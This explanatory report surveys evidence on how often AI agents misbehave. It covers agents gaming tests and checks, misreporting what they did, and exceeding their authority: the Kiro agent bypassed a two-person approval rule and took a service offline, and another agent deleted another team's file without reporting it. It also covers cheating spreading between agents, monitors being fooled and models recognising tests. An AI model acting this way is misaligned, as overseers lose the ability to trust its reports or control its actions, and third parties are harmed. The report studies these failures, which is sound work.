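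According to Rogero, the research organisation Transluce searched records of real coding sessions for agents that lied about their success or weakened the checks on their work. It found high rates of both and judged nearly 2% of the sessions severe.

Asking the agent directly may help with one of these problems. When Greenblatt asked whether it had completed the full instructions, the agent typically admitted at once that it hadn't. But when AISI asked models whether they had broken the rules of a test, the models didn't reliably mention their attempts to cheat, and described those attempts as wrong less than half the time. An agent may recognize a missing section more easily than a method that broke the rules. Some of AISI's models may also have misunderstood the rules.

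Researchers can't easily show that agents misrepresent hard-to-check work more often than other work, because they catch fewer of the misrepresentations in it. Suppose agents misrepresent 5% of easily checked work and 20% of hard-to-check work, and researchers catch 80% of the first and 10% of the second. They would record rates of 4% and 2%, and conclude that agents misrepresent easily checked work twice as often. METR's finding that agents do much worse when work needs strategic judgment doesn't settle this either, because it concerns how well agents do the work rather than how honestly they report it.

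### What users complain about

Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents*, searched 163,487 posts from eight Reddit forums for failures in how agents carried out delegated work. They left out complaints that an agent simply wasn't able to do something. A language model picked out 6,623 failures in 4,367 posts and sorted them into 23 types, a scheme the researchers call MANDATE. These are the six most common types, with the gaming of checks for comparison:

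| What the agent did | Share of failures |
|---|---|
| Ran on without making progress | 15.4% |
| Ignored an explicit instruction | 13.0% |
| Departed from the expected or agreed plan | 11.5% |
| Misreported what it had done | 10.3% |
| Used far more time or money than the task needed | 9.1% |
| Acted outside the task | 7.5% |
| Passed a check but missed the point | 1.9% |

Gaming looks rare here, but the figure depends on what counts as gaming. If the user checks the work only by reading the agent's report, an agent that says it updated 15 files when it updated 14 has passed that check. Counting all misreported work as gaming would raise the figure to 12.2%, which would be too high because some of those reports were probably honest mistakes.

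A second collection, Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, gathers 3,607 unverified reports from GitHub, Hacker News and LessWrong. It labels 6.0% as reward hacking and 43.4% as overeagerness, Anthropic's word for cases such as an agent finishing a task by using an access key it shouldn't. One report can have several labels. About 79% of the reports describe negligible or minor harm, and 3.4% describe severe harm.

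Between January 2025 and June 2026, failures to follow instructions or plans fell from 31% to 21% of the Reddit complaints, while complaints about agents that wasted resources or stopped at the wrong time took up a growing share. Mittal and colleagues suggest that models got better at following instructions, so people gave them bigger jobs with more room for waste. These are shares of all complaints, though, so one type's share can shrink just because another type has grown.

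#### What users don't notice

Mittal and colleagues also surveyed 73 experienced users of agents. Each read short scenarios about five of the 23 types and said whether anything similar had happened to them.

| Type of failure | Share of Reddit failures | Participants who had experienced it |
|---|---|---|
| Agreeing with the user against the evidence | 1.4% | 15 of 17 |
| Excessive flattery or apology | 1.3% | 13 of 16 |
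| Getting around a security control | 1.3% | 5 of 17 |
| Gaming a check | 1.9% | 4 of 17 |
| Exposing private information | 2.5% | 1 of 14 |

The order of the 23 types on Reddit was almost unrelated to their order in the survey (a rank correlation of 0.03). Most people have encountered an agent that flatters them, but few post about it. Reddit is therefore useful for identifying kinds of failure but not for estimating how common they are, and Mittal and colleagues use it accordingly.

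Participants thought that the most serious failures were also the hardest to notice. Nobody tested whether they could spot a failure, and only 14 to 17 people rated each type. But if they are right, both columns in the table understate how common the serious types are, because a user who didn't notice their agent gaming the tests would honestly answer that it had never happened to them.

The effect could reverse the order. If people noticed and reported 90% of the runs that go on without progress but only 10% of gamed checks, the Reddit shares of 15.4% and 1.9% would correspond to true frequencies in a ratio of about 17 to 19. Gaming would then be slightly more common.

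#### Cases that reach the news

In *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) sorted 695 incidents from two public databases into 12 types. One is boundary violation, in which the agent accessed or did more than its users understood they had delegated. This is broader than AuthorizationBench's measure of overreach because it includes cases where users couldn't tell what the agent had access to.

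All 12 types occurred both when a person took part in every step and when the agent worked by itself, but the form of the harm changed with autonomy. In one case, an Amazon agent called Kiro, assigned to fix a bug, inherited an engineer's access rights, bypassed a rule that two people must approve changes, and took a cloud service in mainland China offline for about 13 hours. The people who lost the service had never used the agent and couldn't have stopped it.

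The databases rely on press coverage, so they favour newsworthy failures, such as a deleted company database, over ones like an agent repeating the same steps all night. Of the failures reported on Reddit, 15.7% concerned the limits of an agent's authority, including some where the agent asked for permission too often.

### How much depends on the model

The security startup Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. It compares how often 20 models cheat on ordinary tasks. Each figure is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. Some of the figures below come from *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026).

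| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Four open-weight models | 16.6–44.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Gray Swan's rates combine reward hacking with overreach, because it counts tampering with the score, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in storage shared by several teams. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion.

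Small differences in the table may be due to chance. The confidence interval for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, for instance. But chance can't explain the difference between 0.8% and 62.8%, and that difference matters when choosing a model for unsupervised work.

A model's developer is a poor predictor of how often it cheats. Google's models range from 8.0% to 62.8%, and Opus 5 cheated more than three times as often as Opus 5.5. The ranking of models also depends on the kind of failure. According to Faisal, Google's newest models were among the best at resisting malicious instructions hidden in web pages and files.

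Other tests rank the models differently. AISI found that every model it tested tried to cheat on its hacking exercises. *最新安全评估报告*, a Chinese news report (茄子, 2026), gives the rates as 14.1% for GPT-5.4, 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 11.4% for GPT-5.5, 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview. The Claude models had lower rates than OpenAI's on these exercises, while OpenAI has the lowest rates in Gray Swan's newer results. GPT-5.6 Sol had also cheated more often than any other public model on METR's time-horizon tasks.

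OpenAI may have fixed the problem between GPT-5.6 and GPT-6.2, or Gray Swan's scenarios may not trigger it the way AISI's and METR's did. Running the old and new models on the same tests would show which explanation is right. Grok's ranking has been more stable. Grok 4 had the highest rate of gaming in the eight settings that Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues built, and Grok 4.7 came second to last in Gray Swan's tests.

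It is unclear whether more capable models cheat more. AISI saw no clear trend and concluded that the details of a model's training matter a great deal. Rogero lists three other studies. The software company Cursor found more cheating in more capable models, except for OpenAI's, and the benchmark ImpossibleBench found the same, except for Anthropic's. SpecBench found less cheating in more capable models. The results may differ because a more capable agent can find more ways to cheat but has less need to.

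### Agents that share their work

Failures can also cluster within a group of agents. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents from six leading models. The agents could see a shared record of their teammates' submissions. Vaid told them that work would be accepted if it passed the visible tests. In the first round, when the record was still empty, 33% cheated. Among agents that saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated.

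Rejecting a cheat gave only limited protection against further cheating. After an AI reviewer had turned down a teammate's cheat, 34% of agents still cheated. When Vaid changed only the label on the cheat from "accepted" to "rejected", most agents still copied it. They may have learned from the record that a cheat was possible and given that more weight than the verdict.

The cheating also carried over to new problems. Among agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again on a different problem with an empty record, compared with 32% of those that had earlier seen an empty record. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. The network figures alone could reflect similar conditions among neighbours, but the other experiments support a causal explanation because they varied what the agents saw.

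Agents that rarely cheated alone cheated most of the time after seeing a teammate cheat, so testing one agent at a time would miss this effect. When agents share a workspace, a reviewer who rejects a faked test result should also remove it from the shared record.

### What the counts leave out

#### Uneven disclosure

Of the 24 cases in METR's catalogue that come from public documents, 21 are from Anthropic and three from OpenAI. These counts depend on how much each company publishes about its models' misbehaviour, and a company that publishes nothing won't appear at all, so they don't show that Anthropic's agents behave worse.

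METR's inside access had limits too. Companies could leave the project without anyone outside knowing, and they could remove non-public information from the report. METR says that it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to its conclusions. It also tried not to invite comparisons between companies, so its report is of little use for ranking them.

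Companies can only disclose the failures they catch. A METR researcher who spent several weeks inside Anthropic playing a misbehaving model disabled or fooled its monitors with modest effort. METR thinks current models would find it very hard to do the same, because monitors that could also read the researcher's notes would have caught the attempt almost immediately.

The public databases are incomplete even for known incidents. Wang and colleagues checked 280 records that their search had passed over and found that 23 belonged in their collection. At that rate, the search missed about 230 incidents, compared with the 695 it found. The two databases also overlap little. Of the incidents with "agent" in the title, one database had 20 and the other 16, but only six were in both.

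The two databases hold 30 incidents between them. The method ecologists use to estimate an animal population from the overlap between two catches gives a total of about 53 (20 × 16 / 6). It assumes that an incident's presence in one database doesn't affect its chance of being in the other. Famous cases are more likely to be in both, which would make 53 too low, while differences in title wording could hide matches and make it too high.

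#### The auditor matters as much as the agent

The measured rate of cheating on Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, varies widely depending on who looks for it. The US standards agency NIST found cheating in 0.3% of its records, and a second audit found it in 3.4% of successful runs. Kouremetis (2026) tested 22 models in *Every Model Cheats* and found cheating in 37.1% of passes. The average model passed 41.5% of the tasks, but only 26.1% without cheating.

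These figures measure slightly different things. The audits covered different models, and NIST's percentage is of all records, including failed runs. NIST warns that its counts are detections by its tool, not absolute rates. Even with these differences, the spread is too wide to conclude that one model is more honest than another by comparing rates from different audits.

How often agents cheat also depends on their instructions. Kouremetis found that a strict prompt with a list of forbidden methods cut the tendency to cheat from 33.0% to 8.5%, although it made four models cheat more. Tests of the same agent could therefore give very different results depending on whether the prompt is bare or strict.

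*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) plants known shortcuts in tasks that agents carry out in a computer terminal. Software detects whether the agent used one, so no human or model has to judge each run. This gives a reliable count for the planted shortcuts, but an agent might also find one that nobody planted.

#### Tests that models recognise

Models can sometimes detect that they are being tested. Rogero describes Anthropic's finding that Claude Opus 4.6, while answering questions from the search benchmark BrowseComp, sometimes identified the benchmark and looked for its answers. It succeeded twice and failed 16 times.

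If a model recognises that it is being tested, the measured rate could move either way. The model may behave better than it would with a real inbox because it expects a grader to reward honesty, as the late version of o3 did. It may also behave worse because it believes nothing real is at stake, as Mythos 5 did when it decided that the internet was a simulation. Gray Swan keeps its scenarios private so that they don't end up in training data. This makes a particular scenario harder to recognise, but a model can still notice that it is in a test.

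#### How good the studies are

*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula et al., 2026) reviewed 19 studies of behaviour that could lead developers to lose control of an AI system. Three reviewers judged whether each study measured what it claimed to, covered all of that behaviour, and had results that would hold outside the experiment. No study did well on the last criterion.

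The reviewers rated the evidence for reward hacking "weakly plausible". Two studies supported it, but the rates were low and neither confirmed that it arises under natural conditions. The rating describes the quality of the evidence, not how likely reward hacking is. The evidence was weak even though the collection probably leans towards positive findings, since the reviewers chose studies partly for their influence and striking results attract more attention than null ones.

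The review covers models up to mid-2025, so it leaves out most of the evidence from 2026. Anthropic's break-ins and the complaints on Reddit answer part of its main objection, because they show that agents do these things in real systems outside the laboratory. A controlled test is still the better way to find out how often they do them.

### Which patterns several sources support

A pattern is more convincing when it appears in sources with different weaknesses, but some of the sources overlap. METR's catalogue takes 21 of its cases from Anthropic's reports, and Rogero's review cites METR, so a case that appears in all three is still one piece of evidence. The table counts each body of data once.

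| Pattern | Separate sources | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Agents cheat more when honest work is hard or impossible | METR, Thaman, Anthropic's replays, one case from AISI | Nearly all from tests |
| Agents overstate what they have done | Redwood Research, Transluce, Mittal and colleagues | None shows how much more common this is on hard-to-check work |
| Agents often exceed their authority | Mittal and colleagues, Reward Hacking in the Wild, AuthorizationBench | Each draws the boundary differently |
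| Models differ greatly in how often they cheat | Gray Swan, Thaman | The order changes with the test and the model version |
| Cheating spreads between agents | Vaid | Experiments only |
| Worse failures are harder to notice | Mittal and colleagues | Users' opinions, with at most 17 per type |
| Agents often run on without progress | Mittal and colleagues | Reddit posts and a small survey |

The number of sources also reflects what researchers choose to study. Continuing to run without making progress was one of the failures that survey participants had experienced most often, yet Mittal and colleagues found less research on it than on any other type. Fewer participants had experienced exposure of private information than any other failure, but it has an established research community.
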